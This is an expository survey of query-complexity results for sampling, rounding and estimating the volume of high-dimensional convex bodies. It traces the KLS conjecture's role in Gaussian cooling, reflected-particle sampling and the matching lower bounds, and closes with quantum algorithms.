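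The complexity therefore depends on whether W stays of order n. The Gaussian factor guarantees only that W is at most 4σ²·n. With this bound, the doubling that ends at σ² = √n would have complexity n^2.75, which matches the 2025 result.

Another route is to apply the KLS theorem to |X|², which gives W ≤ 100·λ·n, where λ is the largest variance in any direction at that stage. If λ stayed bounded along the chain, W would be of order n. Kook and Vempala conjectured in 2025 that it does, then disproved this later the same year. In *Optimal Covariance Inflation under Gaussian Tilts* (2026), Gao, Ji and Liu determined the exact worst case, in which λ grows to order n^(2/5). Their example is a body that extends far along one axis, but only at points unusually close to that axis. Such points are rare in the uniform distribution, so the body's variance along the axis is still 1. The Gaussian factor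 favours points near the centre, which makes these points common and increases the variance along the axis. With λ this large, the KLS route gives only n^2.7.

Kook and Vempala reached n^2.5 by bounding W directly. They show that although the variance may grow in a few directions along the chain, the sum of the squares of all n variances stays within a logarithmic factor of its original value. GPT 5.5 and 5.6 Pro produced a preliminary version of this proof with guided prompting.

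The logarithm comes from the paper's use of Klartag's 2023 estimate for a constant in a variance bound for quadratic forms. Letwin's July 2026 inequality gives 8 for this constant, while the KLS theorem gives 100. With 8, the paper's formula yields W ≤ 176n at every stage when the body is isotropic and the known point is its mean. The October proofs were therefore not needed even to remove this logarithm.

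The n^2.5 bound depends on where the known point is, as well as on the shape of the body. The theorem assumes a unit ball around that point inside the body. Its general form is

n² · min{R·√L, R^(3/2)·Λ^(1/4)}

queries, up to logarithms. R is the root-mean-square distance of a random point from the known point. L is the largest average squared displacement from it in any direction, and Λ is the largest variance. If the body is isotropic and the known point is the mean, then R = √n and L = Λ = 1, which gives n^2.5.

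The more detailed bound on W behind this formula still gives n^2.5 if the known point is within about n^(1/4) of the mean, but only n^2.75 if the distance is of order √n. Such distant points exist even in the isotropic cube, where a unit ball touching all n walls at a corner has its centre about 0.73·√n from the cube's centre.

The chain's output is a warm start, and a final run of about n² queries brings its distribution as close to uniform as required. The n^2.5 bound also holds for near-isotropic log-concave densities e^(−V), if the algorithm can evaluate V and the region where V is within 10n of its minimum contains the unit ball. For these densities, the algorithm adds one coordinate and samples from the convex region above the graph of V/n. *A unified complexity bound for logconcave sampling* (2026) gives a bound of about n²·C_P evaluations from a warm start, under a similar condition.

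### Why every sampler needs nearly n² queries

Until 2026, the best lower bound for uniform sampling was of order n. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (Vempala, 2026) raised it to order n²/log² n. The new bound applies to every randomized algorithm that uses a membership oracle and gets within total variation distance 0.1 of uniform on every convex body between a unit ball and a ball of radius of order n^(3/2).

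The hard bodies are parallelepipeds, which are slanted boxes. The first n − 1 pairs of opposite walls are about distance 1 from the centre, and their directions are random and hidden. The last pair is either about L or about 3L from the centre, where L is of order n. Each body is therefore long in one hidden direction, perpendicular to the other n − 1 wall directions. Two thirds of the longer body's volume lies beyond the end walls of the shorter one, and nearly all points there lie close to the hidden direction as seen from the centre. An accurate random point from the longer body therefore usually reveals that direction.

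This direction depends on all the hidden walls together, and each answer restricts them one at a time, so order n queries need not be enough even though specifying a direction takes only about n numbers. To make the problem easier, Vempala lets the oracle also report the first wall that a rejected point violates, and on which side. Given all the answers, the hidden wall directions are still independent, each within its own convex region.

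The central lemma shows that locating the common perpendicular typically requires regions whose joint probability is at most exp(−a·n²/log n), for a universal constant a > 0. Each query has at most 2n + 1 possible answers, so T queries can distinguish at most (2n + 1)^T cases. Reaching probabilities that small therefore takes about n²/log² n queries.

This lower bound and the n^2.5 algorithm cover different inputs. The hard bodies in the lower bound are far from isotropic, and they are hard only because their long direction is difficult to find. A body in arbitrary position must be rounded before the n^2.5 algorithm can be used, and the best known rounding method takes about n³ queries, so the gap for general bodies is between n² and n³. For near-isotropic bodies, the gap is between n^2.5 and the n² that suffices from a warm start. Vempala's theorem does not show that even n² queries are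 necessary for these bodies.

Kook and Vempala consider it conceivable that n^2.5 is optimal for cold starts, because the ball walk needs that many accepted moves from its worst start, near the tip of a cone. This evidence concerns only the ball walk, and an algorithm that uses a chain of Gaussians never has to start there. No known result rules out a cold-start algorithm for near-isotropic bodies that removes the remaining factor of √n.

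## How many queries does it take to round a convex body?

Rounding a convex body takes about n³ queries, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm that works for every body can do much better. Liu and colleagues proved both bounds in October 2026. The best earlier algorithm took about n^3.5 queries. Progress on the KLS conjecture had lowered its bound from n⁴, but reaching n³ required a faster way to sample from stretched bodies.

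### A box with one long side

Rounding a convex body means finding a shift and a linear change of coordinates that make it nearly isotropic. Liu and colleagues require a variance between 1/2 and 2 in every direction and a mean within 1/2 of the origin. The n² mixing bounds for the ball walk and hit-and-run hold only for bodies in roughly this position. For any other body, the ball walk needs about n²·κ queries per sample from a warm start, where κ is the largest variance in any direction, measured in units that give the known ball inside the body radius 1.

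The isotropic cube in 1,000 dimensions has sides of length 3.46. Stretching one side by a factor of 100 raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 10,000. The other 999 pairs of walls still limit the ball walk to short steps, so it has to cover 100 times the distance with steps of the same length. A random walk needs 100² times as many steps to do that, so the 11 million steps it needs on the cube with δ = 1/√n become about 110 billion on the stretched box. Dividing the stretched coordinate by 100 turns the box back into the cube.

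A membership oracle doesn't directly give the direction of the long side. An algorithm could estimate it from a few random points, but the long side makes random points hard to get. Two random points of this box differ by about 115 on average along the long side and by about 45 in all the other directions combined, so the line through them is typically within about 21 degrees of the long side.

Deterministic methods can only partly round a convex body. Kook and Vempala note that the ellipsoid method, a classical optimization algorithm, can transform any convex body so that it contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a ball of radius n^(3/2). A long cylinder can meet both conditions and still have variance of order n³ along its axis, so κ can be of order n³. At n²·κ queries per sample, a single random point could still take n⁵ queries.

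### Learning the shape from a few samples

About n random points are enough to estimate the covariance matrix of a log-concave distribution to within a constant factor. Fewer cannot be enough, because any n points lie in a common hyperplane, and the estimated variance perpendicular to it is zero.

Jia and colleagues first treat well-rounded bodies. These contain the unit ball, and their points have an average squared distance from the origin of order n. Every isotropic body is well-rounded, but a well-rounded body can have nearly all of its variance in one direction. In that case κ is of order n and one sample takes about n³ queries, so n samples take about n⁴.

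Their algorithm takes few samples while sampling is slow and more as it gets faster. Let r be the radius of a ball that fits inside the body in the current coordinates, initially about 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw about r² random points and estimate the covariance matrix from them.
2. Stretch the body by a factor of two in every direction where the estimated variance is at most n.
3. Replace r by almost 2r, since a ball of that radius now fits inside.

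The rounds stop when r² is close to n. The body is then round enough for a final batch of about n samples, which gives an accurate covariance matrix.

An estimate from only r² points is crude, with an error of roughly the total variance (summed over all directions) divided by r². The total variance starts at order n and grows by at most a factor of four per round, while r² grows by a factor of almost four. The total therefore stays near r²·n and the error near n, so the estimate is accurate enough to identify the directions whose variance is well above n.

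Those directions don't need stretching. An isotropic convex body contains the unit ball around its mean, so any convex body extends at least one standard deviation from its mean in every direction. In the unstretched directions, the standard deviation is of order √n, much more than r. In the stretched directions, the old ball's radius has doubled to 2r. A convex body contains every segment between these two parts, and those segments together fill a ball of radius almost 2r.

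Kook and Zhang (2024) explain in *Covariance estimation using Markov chain Monte Carlo* why every round takes the same number of queries. Stretching affects only directions with variance up to about n, so κ stays of order n, apart from a logarithm. If the body contains a ball of radius r, each sample takes about n²·κ/r² queries, or n³/r². A round of r² samples therefore takes about n³ queries, whatever r is. At n = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first round draws one point using a billion queries, and the last draws 1,000 points using a million queries each. The algorithm needs only one cold start, because applying the same stretch to a random point of the old body gives a random point of the new one.

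Jia and colleagues ran several walks in parallel from one warm sample and then applied an estimate for independent points, although the shared start makes the points slightly dependent. Kook and Zhang take successive points from a single run of In-and-Out. They prove that about the same number of points suffices as with independent sampling, if the walk runs long enough between points.

The number of steps the walk needs between samples depends on the Poincaré constant, which for a body with largest variance κ is at most of order ψ_n²·κ. The program has to fix the number of steps in advance, using the best proven bound on ψ_n. A better bound therefore shortens the program's runs, whereas for most of the results in earlier sections it only improves our knowledge of a walk that runs as before. Rounding a well-rounded body takes about n³·ψ_n² queries.

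### Why the body has to grow slowly

A general body may not be well-rounded, so Jia and colleagues round it in stages. They intersect the body with a ball, initially the known ball inside it, and make the intersection isotropic. They then enlarge the ball, round the new intersection starting from the coordinates they already have, and repeat until the ball contains the whole body. This works as long as each enlarged piece is well-rounded in the coordinates of the previous piece.

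We can bound how far the ball can grow in one step by comparing volumes. Suppose the current piece is isotropic and the radius grows by a factor of 1 + a. The new piece fits inside a copy of the old piece enlarged by the same factor, and that copy has at most (1 + a)ⁿ times the volume of the new piece. So any region's share of the volume of the new piece is at most (1 + a)ⁿ times its share of the enlarged copy. Grigoris Paouris proved that, for some universal constant c > 0 and all large enough s, the share of an isotropic body that lies more than s√n from its centre is at most exp(−c·s·√n).

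With a = 1/√n, the factor (1 + a)ⁿ is at most exp(√n), and the Paouris bound outweighs it once s exceeds a constant. Nearly all of the new piece therefore lies within a distance of order √n, and the piece is well-rounded. If the radius doubles instead, the factor is 2ⁿ, and the Paouris bound outweighs it only when s is of order √n, which allows distances of order n and a total variance of order n².

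Growing the radius 1,000-fold would take ten doublings. Enlarging it by a factor of 1 + 1/√n each time takes about 222 steps at n = 1,000, and the number of steps grows like √n. This extra factor of √n raises the query count from n³·ψ_n² for a well-rounded body to n^3.5·ψ_n² for an arbitrary one.

The first version of the paper, from 2020, doubled the radius and so claimed n³·ψ_n² for every body. Its lemma about doubling assumes that a ball cuts off the piece, but in the coordinates that make the piece isotropic, the ball becomes an ellipsoid, which the lemma doesn't cover. Jia and colleagues still claimed n³ in a 2022 revision. The 2026 journal version uses the small steps and conjectures that doubling the ellipsoid would also be safe.

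Liu and colleagues disproved this conjecture by constructing a body K and an ellipsoid E that are symmetric about the same centre. The intersection of K and E is isotropic, so its total variance is n. Doubling the size of E raises the total variance of the intersection to order n², the largest order the volume comparison allows.

The formula n^3.5·ψ_n² shows most clearly how progress on the KLS conjecture leads to a faster algorithm. With the 2017 bound of n^(1/4) on ψ_n, it gives n⁴, which only matches Lovász and Vempala's 2003 rounding algorithm. Chen's 2021 bound lowers it to n^3.5, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, and the 2022 bounds reduce that factor to a power of log n. Going from n⁴ to n^3.5 reduces the bound by a factor of 32 at n = 1,000 and 1,000 at n = 1,000,000. The KLS theorem makes ψ_n a constant, but the formula still includes a factor of √n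 from the small steps.

### A particle that reflects off the walls

The ball walk is slow on a stretched body because it keeps changing direction. It needs a number of steps proportional to L² to travel a distance L along the long side, whereas a particle moving at constant velocity needs only time proportional to L.

Liu and colleagues simulate a particle that reflects off the body's surface like a billiard ball, occasionally picks a new random velocity, and takes small Gaussian steps at random times. If the body contains the unit ball and the starting distribution is M-warm for a fixed M, the simulation gets within any fixed total variation distance of the uniform distribution using about n²·√κ queries on average.

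The particle needs new velocities because reflections alone may not mix its motion. In a box with sides parallel to the axes, a reflection reverses only one component of the velocity, so without new velocities, the particle would keep the same speed along each axis forever. But if it picks new velocities too often, it changes direction as often as a random walk and loses its advantage over one.

The √κ comes from a theorem by Andreas Eberle and Francis Lörler on the relaxation time, which is roughly the time in which the error shrinks by a constant factor. A diffusion's relaxation time is of order C_P. Eberle and Lörler's bound for reflected motion of this kind is of order √C_P, which gives √κ because C_P is of order κ.

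A rough count for a body with smooth walls suggests why each unit of time takes about n² queries. If the velocity is a standard Gaussian vector, the particle moves about one unit per unit of time in any given direction. A body that contains the unit ball has surface area at most n times its volume, so a particle at a uniformly random point hits the surface at most about 0.4·n times per unit of time on average. To compute a reflection, the algorithm needs the direction of the wall, which has about n unknown components. A membership oracle answers each query with only yes or no, so finding the direction takes at least order n queries. Multiplying the number of hits by the queries per hit gives about n².

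With all constants set to 1, the bound for the box with κ = 10,000 in 1,000 dimensions falls from 10 billion queries per sample to 100 million. For an isotropic body, the bound stays at one million.

### Halving the Gaussian weight

With this sampler, an algorithm can afford to enlarge the body in big steps. Instead of a growing ball, Liu and colleagues use Gaussian cooling, the same kind of chain that provides warm starts. The density in each phase is proportional to

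exp(−t·|x − x₀|²/2),

where x₀ is the centre of the known ball. Each phase halves t, which starts out large, and finds coordinates that make the new distribution nearly isotropic. Once t is so small that the weight hardly varies over the body, the same coordinates also round the body itself.

The number of phases grows logarithmically. For a body between balls of radius 1 and n^(3/2), when n = 1,000, about 66 halvings bring t from its starting value to one over the squared outer radius. Growing a ball by a factor of 1 + 1/√n at each step would take about 333 steps for the same body. When n = 1,000,000, the first method takes about 126 halvings and the second about 20,700 steps.

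This has the same drawback as doubling the ball. In the coordinates from the previous phase, the total variance can jump to order n², up to logarithms, and most of it may be in one direction. With κ = n², the ball walk would need n⁴ queries for a single sample, while the reflected particle needs n³.

That is acceptable for one sample but not for n, so Liu and colleagues also start with few samples and stretch the thin directions. They prove that after a halving, the k-th largest standard deviation of the new distribution is at most about n/k, up to logarithms. The standard deviations therefore add up to at most about n, again up to logarithms, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is about log n. The proof relies on Klartag and Lehec's solution of Bourgain's slicing problem, which shows that every convex body of volume 1 has a flat cross-section whose area is at least a universal constant.

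This bound on the sum also limits how many samples each round needs. When a ball of radius r fits inside the body, about r samples are enough to find the directions to stretch, and each sample takes about n³/r queries. The table compares the two algorithms, omitting constants, logarithms and factors of ψ_n.

| | Jia and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change from one phase to the next | radius grows by a factor of 1 + 1/√n | Gaussian weight t halves |
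| Largest variance at the start of a phase | n | n² |
| Samples per round | r² | r |
| Queries per sample | n³/r² | n³/r |
| Queries per phase | n³ | n³ |
| Phases | √n | a logarithmic number |
| Total | n^3.5 | n³ |

Only the coordinates carry over from one phase to the next. Halving t changes the distribution so much that samples from the old distribution are not a warm start for the new one. Each batch of samples therefore begins with its own chain of closely spaced Gaussian weights, and these chains also fit within n³ queries per phase.

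The n³ bound extends to log-concave densities e^(−V) if the algorithm can evaluate V. The algorithm must also be given a ball on which V exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times n, and a bound on the average squared distance from the ball's centre. The previous bound for this problem was also n^3.5, due to Kook and Vempala.

The KLS theorem contributes very little to this result. The paper appeared on 6 October 2026, two days after the first complete proof of the conjecture, and uses Klartag's 2023 bound on C_P, which has an extra factor of log n. The relaxation time depends on √C_P, so the theorem removes only a factor of √(log n) from the sampler's bound, a factor the Õ notation already hides. Using the theorem with the ball walk instead of the particle could not have improved n^3.5 to n³, because the ball walk takes about n²·κ steps on a stretched box, whatever the value of ψ_n.

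Liu and colleagues describe in detail how much they relied on AI. By April 2026 they had a bound of about n^3.25 for symmetric bodies. In July they prompted GPT 5.6 Sol directly, and it extended this bound to all bodies and produced a lower bound of about n³. In mid-September they asked GPT 6 Astra to improve the manuscript, and it found the n³ algorithm with a method that skips most of their earlier steps. Soon afterwards they tried to get it to find the algorithm again, but failed. They found the counterexample to doubling by hand.

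### A direction hidden in the centre of mass

Any randomized algorithm that can round every convex body needs at least order n³/log² n queries in the worst case. The bodies that Liu and colleagues use to prove this already have almost the same variance in every direction, so they need hardly any stretching, and the hard part is finding their centre of mass.

Each body has up to n¹⁰⁰ flat walls. To build one, draw independent standard Gaussian vectors Z₁, Z₂ and so on, one for each wall, and add the same small random vector Ξ to all of them. The body consists of all points x with

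(Z_i + Ξ)·x ≤ 1 for every i.

Each coordinate of Ξ has a standard deviation of order √(log n)/n, compared with 1 for the coordinates of Z_i. Adding Ξ moves the walls slightly closer to the origin on the side Ξ points towards and slightly farther away on the opposite side. In high dimensions, this is enough to move the centre of mass away from the origin, in the direction opposite to Ξ, by about four times the body's standard deviation in any one direction.

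A successful rounding must locate the centre of mass to within about 0.7 of that standard deviation, which reveals the direction of Ξ to within 60 degrees. The directions within 60 degrees of a given one make up an exponentially small fraction of the sphere, so identifying the right part requires order n bits of information.

A heuristic calculation gives the same number of queries as the proof. Suppose, as in Vempala's lower bound for sampling, that the oracle also reports which wall a rejected point violates. Each answer then carries information of order log n, and a wall has n unknown coordinates, so locating one wall takes at least order n/log n queries. But even an exactly known wall gives little information about Ξ, because the wall's own random vector Z_i is much larger than Ξ. To average out these random vectors, an algorithm has to combine about n²/log n walls, which brings the total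 to order n³/log² n queries. The proof makes this rigorous for algorithms that choose each query based on all previous answers, by showing that q answers contain information of order at most q·log² n/n² about Ξ.

The obvious method is to average about n random points, which is accurate enough. From a warm start, each point takes about n² queries because the body is nearly isotropic up to scale. The total is about n³ queries, so by the lower bound, no method can beat simple averaging here by more than logarithmic factors.

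These bounds describe how the number of queries grows with n, and the constants in the proof are weak. At n = 1,000 the bounds rule out nothing of interest. At n = 1,000,000 they show only that about 200 million queries are needed, whereas n³ is 10¹⁸. The argument also gives no bound for bodies that are symmetric about a known point, because their centre of mass is known from the start, so it does not settle whether such bodies need fewer than n³ queries.

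## How fast can the volume of a convex body now be computed?

An algorithm can now estimate the volume of any convex body to within relative error ε using about n³/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The first polynomial-time algorithm, in 1989, needed about n²³. Liu and colleagues achieved the current bound in October 2026 by reducing the number of queries needed for rounding to about n³. The KLS theorem changes only the logarithmic factors, because Gaussian cooling already needed only about n³ queries for well-rounded bodies without using the conjecture.

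### Why the queries have to be random

György Elekes found a short argument for why deterministic algorithms fail. Suppose an algorithm knows that the body lies inside the unit ball, and the oracle answers yes to every query in that ball. The body could be the whole ball or just the convex hull of the queried points (the smallest convex set that contains them), because both would give the same answers.

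In high dimensions, the hull fills only a tiny fraction of the unit ball. The balls whose diameters are the segments from the centre to each queried point xᵢ together cover the hull. This is because any point z of the hull is a weighted average of the xᵢ, so |z|² is the same weighted average of the products z·xᵢ. At least one of these products is therefore |z|² or more, which is the condition for z to lie in the ball for that xᵢ. Each ball has radius at most 1/2, so it has at most 2⁻ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. After 10 billion queries in 100 dimensions, the hull has less than 10⁻²⁰ of the unit ball's volume, so any estimate is wrong by a factor of at least 10 billion for one of the two bodies.

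Rademacher and Vempala, in *Dispersion of Mass and the Complexity of Randomized Geometric Algorithms*, quote a stronger theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. Suppose a deterministic algorithm makes at most nᵃ queries about a body that lies between balls of radius 1 and n, and then gives a lower and an upper bound on the volume. For some body, the ratio of the two bounds is at least

(c·n/(a·log n))ⁿ,

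where c is a universal constant. The two radii alone already pin down the volume to within a factor of nⁿ, so polynomially many queries barely help.

These arguments build the bad body around the queries, which is possible only if the queries are predictable. Random queries aren't predictable, but Rademacher and Vempala note that even a randomized algorithm needs exponentially many queries if it chooses them all before seeing any answers. In a random walk, each query depends on the answers so far.

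### A volume as a product of ratios

The growing pieces of the 1989 algorithm, from a small ball K₀ to the whole body K_m = K, turn the volume into a known quantity times a product of ratios:

vol(K) = vol(K₀) · [vol(K₁)/vol(K₀)] · … · [vol(K_m)/vol(K_{m−1})].

A 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 2 has volume 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The unit ball inside it has volume 0.0258, so the cube is about 41 million times as large. If we didn't know the cube's volume and estimated it by drawing uniform random points from the cube and counting how many fell in the ball, we would need about 16 billion points for a typical error of 5%.

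The radius now grows by 3.5%, a factor of 2^(1/20), at each stage. The corners of the cube are 4.47 from the centre, so the ball reaches them after 44 stages. At least half of the random points from each piece fall in the piece before it, so with k points, the estimated ratio has a typical relative error of at most 1/√k.

The errors in the 44 ratios multiply. If every ratio were 1% too high, the product would be 55% too high. But independent errors partly cancel, so typical errors of 1% in each ratio produce an error of only about √44 × 1%, or 6.6%, in the product. To get the product to within 5%, we need each ratio to within 0.75%. That takes 17,600 points per stage, or about 774,000 in total. Without the cancellation, we would need each ratio to within 0.11%, which would take 34 million points in total.

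In general, m stages need about m/ε² points each, or m²/ε² in total. Jia and colleagues credit this variance analysis to Dyer and Frieze.

A random walk produces points whose distribution is only close to uniform. Jia and colleagues describe the standard way to handle this, called "divine intervention". If a point's distribution is within total variation distance ν of uniform, we can treat the point as exactly uniform except with probability ν. With ν = 10⁻⁸, the chance that any of the 774,000 points is an exception is below 1%. Such a small ν is practical because the mixing time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ν.

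### From n²³ to n⁴

The total number of queries is the number of stages times the points per stage times the queries per point. The table follows the history given by Jia and colleagues up to 2015 and adds the two later results. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the factor 1/ε².

| Date | New ingredient | Queries | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | first polynomial-time algorithm | n²³ | 10⁴⁶ |
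| 1990 | better isoperimetry | n¹⁶ | 10³² |
| 1990 | ball walk | n¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 1990 | better error analysis | n⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1993 | localization lemma | n⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 1997 | speedy walk, isotropic position | n⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| 2003 | simulated annealing, hit-and-run | n⁴ | 100 million |
| 2015 | Gaussian cooling, for well-rounded bodies only | n³ | 1 million |
| 2026 | rounding with few samples at first | n^3.5 | 10 million |
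| October 2026 | rounding with a reflected particle | n³ | 1 million |

For the 1989 algorithm, Jia and colleagues give the new ingredient as "Everything".

The algorithm of Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits takes about n⁵ queries because it has about n stages, each stage uses n points, and each point takes n³ queries. The n³ relies on keeping every piece well-rounded, so the algorithm alternates between estimating a ratio and improving the coordinates, using random points for both.

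Lovász and Vempala reduced the first two factors to √n each by replacing the growing pieces with a changing weight. They add one coordinate, the height, and sharpen the bottom of the resulting body into a cone, like a pencil. They then sample points from this body with density proportional to e^(−ah), where h is the height. When a is large, nearly all the mass is near the tip, where the shape is a simple cone. As a decreases, the distribution spreads out until it is nearly uniform. This is a form of simulated annealing, an optimization method that usually runs in the opposite direction to concentrate the distribution.

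To estimate the ratio between two stages, the algorithm averages e^((a−a′)h) over points from the old distribution, where a′ is the new value of a. In a 100-dimensional cone with a = 1.1·a′, the integral of the weight grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, but the relative variance of a single point's contribution is only 0.99⁻¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7. Counting the points that fall in a region with 1/13,800 of the volume would have a relative variance of about 13,800. The smooth weight does better because every point contributes to the average.

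In n dimensions, the parameter a can therefore shrink by a factor of 1 + 1/√n per stage, so about √n stages are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Each stage needs about √n points, which makes about n points in total, at n³ queries each.

Since only n points were needed in total, the next improvement had to come from reducing the n³ queries per point. In 2003, Lovász and Vempala thought that proving a variant of the slicing conjecture might lead to an n³ algorithm, but only if someone also solved several problems with reaching isotropic position. For the next decade, the KLS conjecture was the only known route to n³.

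### Gaussian cooling

Cousins and Vempala (2014) took a different approach in *Gaussian Cooling and O∗(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume*. Their algorithm requires a well-rounded body and uses the chain of restricted Gaussians that also provides warm starts for sampling.

The version they write out assumes the body lies in a ball of radius C√n. The variance σ² of the Gaussian factor starts at 1/(4n), where nearly all of the full Gaussian lies in the unit ball. It grows by a factor of 1 + 1/n per stage until σ² = 1, and by a factor of 1 + σ²/(2C²n) per stage after that, so the steps get larger as the distribution spreads out. Once σ² passes C²n, one last step leads to the uniform distribution.

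If X is a random point from the current stage and σ′² is the next variance, the algorithm averages

Y = exp(|X|²/(2σ²) − |X|²/(2σ′²)).

The mean of Y is the ratio of the two integrals. Cousins and Vempala prove that the relative variance of Y is at most about σ²/(2C²n) once σ² exceeds 1. Doubling σ² takes about C²n/σ² stages, so the relative variances over each doubling add up to less than 1, whatever σ² is. The number of points per stage therefore doesn't have to grow with n, except by logarithmic factors.

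Each point takes about σ²·n² queries. Multiplying this by the n/σ² stages of a doubling gives n³, again for any σ².

The cube with sides of length 2 has C = 1. At n = 1,000, doubling σ² from 1 to 2 takes about 1,000 stages, with one to two million queries per point. Doubling it from 250 to 500 takes only four stages, but each point needs 250 to 500 million queries. With one point per stage, and ignoring constants and logarithms, either doubling takes about 1.4 billion queries. If σ² kept growing by only 0.1% per stage, the later doubling would take about 700 stages and about 250 billion queries.

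The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. As written, the algorithm takes more than 10²⁴ steps for each point at n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

If σ² stops at 1, the same method computes the probability that a standard Gaussian point falls in the body. This takes about n³/ε² queries for any convex body that contains the unit ball, with no rounding.

### Why cooling did not need the conjecture

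The sampling bound of σ²·n² queries needs an isoperimetric inequality, and Cousins and Vempala prove one for any log-concave density multiplied by a Gaussian factor of variance σ². If two sets S₁ and S₂ are a distance t apart, the region between them has mass at least

(ln 2) · (t/σ) · π(S₁) · π(S₂),

where π is the distribution. This amounts to the KLS conjecture for these distributions, with σ² in place of the largest variance.

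Like the 1995 paper, the proof uses the localization lemma to reduce the inequality to needles. In one dimension, the inequality holds with σ replaced by the standard deviation along the needle. For the uniform distribution on an isotropic body, this standard deviation can be large. The body's variance is 1 in every direction, but isotropy does not limit the length of a single needle, which can run from one corner to another. This is why localization alone gave only √n.

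A Gaussian factor with variance σ², by contrast, remains Gaussian with the same variance when restricted to any line. By the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, multiplying a Gaussian by a log-concave function cannot increase its variance. The standard deviation along every needle is therefore at most σ, however long the needle is.

This guarantee gets weaker as σ grows. Near the end, when σ² is of order n, the bound is n³ queries per point, the same as in 2003. By then only a few points are left to draw, so the total is still n³ queries.

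A proof of the KLS conjecture would not have lowered the exponent of this algorithm. The stages around σ² = 1 need about n points, with n² queries for each, and in those stages the Gaussian factor already gives as good an inequality as the KLS theorem does, up to a constant.

### The cost for an arbitrary body

After Cousins and Vempala's algorithm, rounding was the step that took the most queries. Liu and colleagues' rounding algorithm takes about n³ queries, and they show that its output meets the requirements of Gaussian cooling. The rounded body contains a ball of radius 0.207 around the origin, and its average squared distance from the origin is at most 2n + 1/4. Enlarging the body by a factor of 4.83 turns the ball into a unit ball and raises the bound on the average squared distance to about 47n, still of order n. The algorithm estimates the volume of the enlarged body and divides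 by the factor by which the change of coordinates multiplied volumes. We know that factor exactly, so dividing by it doesn't change the relative error.

Rounding takes n³ queries once and cooling takes n³/ε², so the total is Õ(n³/ε²). The previous bound was n^3.5 + n³/ε². Which term dominated depended on the accuracy:

| Constants and logarithms set to 1 | Previous bound | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
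| n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 | 132 billion | 101 billion |
| n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 | 1.1 · 10²¹ | 1.0 · 10²⁰ |

In 1,000 dimensions, cooling already took most of the queries, and faster rounding reduces the total by less than a quarter. In a million dimensions, it reduces the total by a factor of 11.

For a polytope with m inequalities, checking one point takes about mn multiplications, so n³/ε² queries take about m·n⁴/ε² operations.

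This bound depends very little on the KLS theorem. Gaussian cooling uses no bound on ψ_n, and in rounding the theorem removes only a factor of √(log n), about 2.6 at n = 1,000. Earlier progress on the conjecture helped more. With only the 1995 bound, the guarantee for the same sampler on a near-isotropic body would be n^2.5 queries per point, and rounding, which ends with a batch of about n points, would take n^3.5 queries.

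The theorem completes the route that Lovász and Vempala suggested in 2003. Zhang's bound for hit-and-run covers the exponential weights in their algorithm. From a warm start in near-isotropic position, each point now takes about n² queries instead of n³, so the algorithm's n points take about n³ queries in total. By October 2026, this route was a second way to reach a bound that Gaussian cooling had already achieved.

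### Between n² and n³

Rademacher and Vempala proved that every randomized algorithm needs at least order n²/log n queries to estimate the volume to within a certain constant factor. At the time, the best algorithm needed order n⁴ queries, and people expected n³ to be possible. Their proof uses parallelepipeds as the hard cases. Each consists of the points x where every coordinate of Ax is between −1 and 1, for a hidden n × n matrix A. Its volume is 2ⁿ/|det A|, so estimating the volume means estimating |det A|.

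The lower-bound proof uses the same more informative oracle as Vempala's later bound for sampling, so each answer restricts the rows of A separately. Its central lemma shows that if the answers divide the possible matrices into at most 2^(n²−2) groups, the determinant still varies by more than a constant factor within most of them. Each query has at most 2n + 1 possible answers, so creating more groups than that takes about n²/log n queries. At n = 1,000, this is about 91,000 queries for an algorithm that is almost never wrong.

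Vempala's 2026 construction also gives a lower bound of n²/log² n for computing volume, and it applies to less elongated bodies. It uses slanted boxes of two possible lengths, the longer with three times the volume of the shorter. The algorithm must bound the volume from below and above to within a factor of two, and no such pair of bounds is right for both boxes. It therefore has to find a point that is in one box but not the other.

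Better arguments about parallelepipeds cannot close the gap to n³. Rademacher and Vempala point out that about n²·log n queries are enough to closely approximate the whole matrix A, and therefore to estimate the volume. A stronger lower bound needs bodies that are harder to describe. Liu and colleagues used such bodies to show that rounding takes about n³ queries, using up to n¹⁰⁰ walls. But they hid information in the centre of mass, and nobody has shown that estimating the volume requires finding that information.

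A faster algorithm would have to improve both the rounding and the sampling that follows it. After rounding, it would need fewer than n random points, or fewer than n² queries per point. It might achieve this by sharing information between points, since the known lower bounds for sampling apply to a single point and can't simply be multiplied by n for n points. It would also have to avoid full rounding, which cannot take much less than n³ queries.

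That may be possible, because Gaussian cooling requires only a well-rounded body. The bodies used to prove the lower bound on rounding lie between two known balls whose radii differ by a factor of less than √n, so they are already well-rounded and cooling could start on them immediately. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out a faster preparation that makes a body well-rounded without finding its exact centre.

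### Quantum algorithms

A quantum computer could query the oracle about a superposition of many points at once. Zhang (2026), in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation*, gives an algorithm for this setting whose number of queries is at most

n^2.5·ψ_n + n^1.5·ψ_n/ε,

times a power of log(nR/(εr)), where R and r are the radii of the known outer and inner balls. (The paper writes ψ for the reciprocal of the KLS constant.) Zhang still describes the conjecture as open and uses Letwin's bound, having learned of the first version of Song and Zhang's paper two days before finishing. With ψ_n bounded by a constant, the formula becomes

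n^2.5 + n^1.5/ε,

up to logarithms. The proof removes a factor of (log n)^(1/4), which is 1.6 at n = 1,000. The progress since 1995 removed much more, because a ψ_n of order √n would give n³ + n²/ε.

The KLS constant appears here without a square because a quantum walk needs only about the square root of the classical number of steps, so the ball walk's n²·ψ_n² steps correspond to about n·ψ_n quantum queries.

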